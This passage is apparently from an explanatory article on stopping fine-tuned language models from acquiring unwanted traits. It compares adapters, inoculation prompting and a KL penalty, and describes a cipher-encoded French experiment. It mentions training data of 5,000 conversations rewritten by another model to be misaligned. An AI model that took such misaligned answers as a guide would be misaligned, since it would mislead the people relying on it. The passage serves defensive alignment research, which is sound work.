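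Averaged over nine setups, their three versions of the method had the best observed trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. The margin over inoculation prompting is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide. A more conventional change to the loss, a KL penalty for drifting from the original model on neutral text, did worst overall.

The adapters had a clearer advantage when no instruction could produce the unwanted trait. In one setup, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher the model didn't know. Instructions failed to stop the model from learning the cipher. With the adapters, it learned to speak French without reliably acquiring the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training.

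How much control someone has over training therefore depends on what they are allowed to change. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where they supplied the prompts and answers but did not write the training code. In that position, editing a prompt achieves something that would otherwise require access to the loss. A developer with full access can use an adapter instead, but needs examples of the unwanted trait to train it on. In one setup, Riché and colleagues used 5,000 conversations that another model had rewritten to make the answers misaligned.
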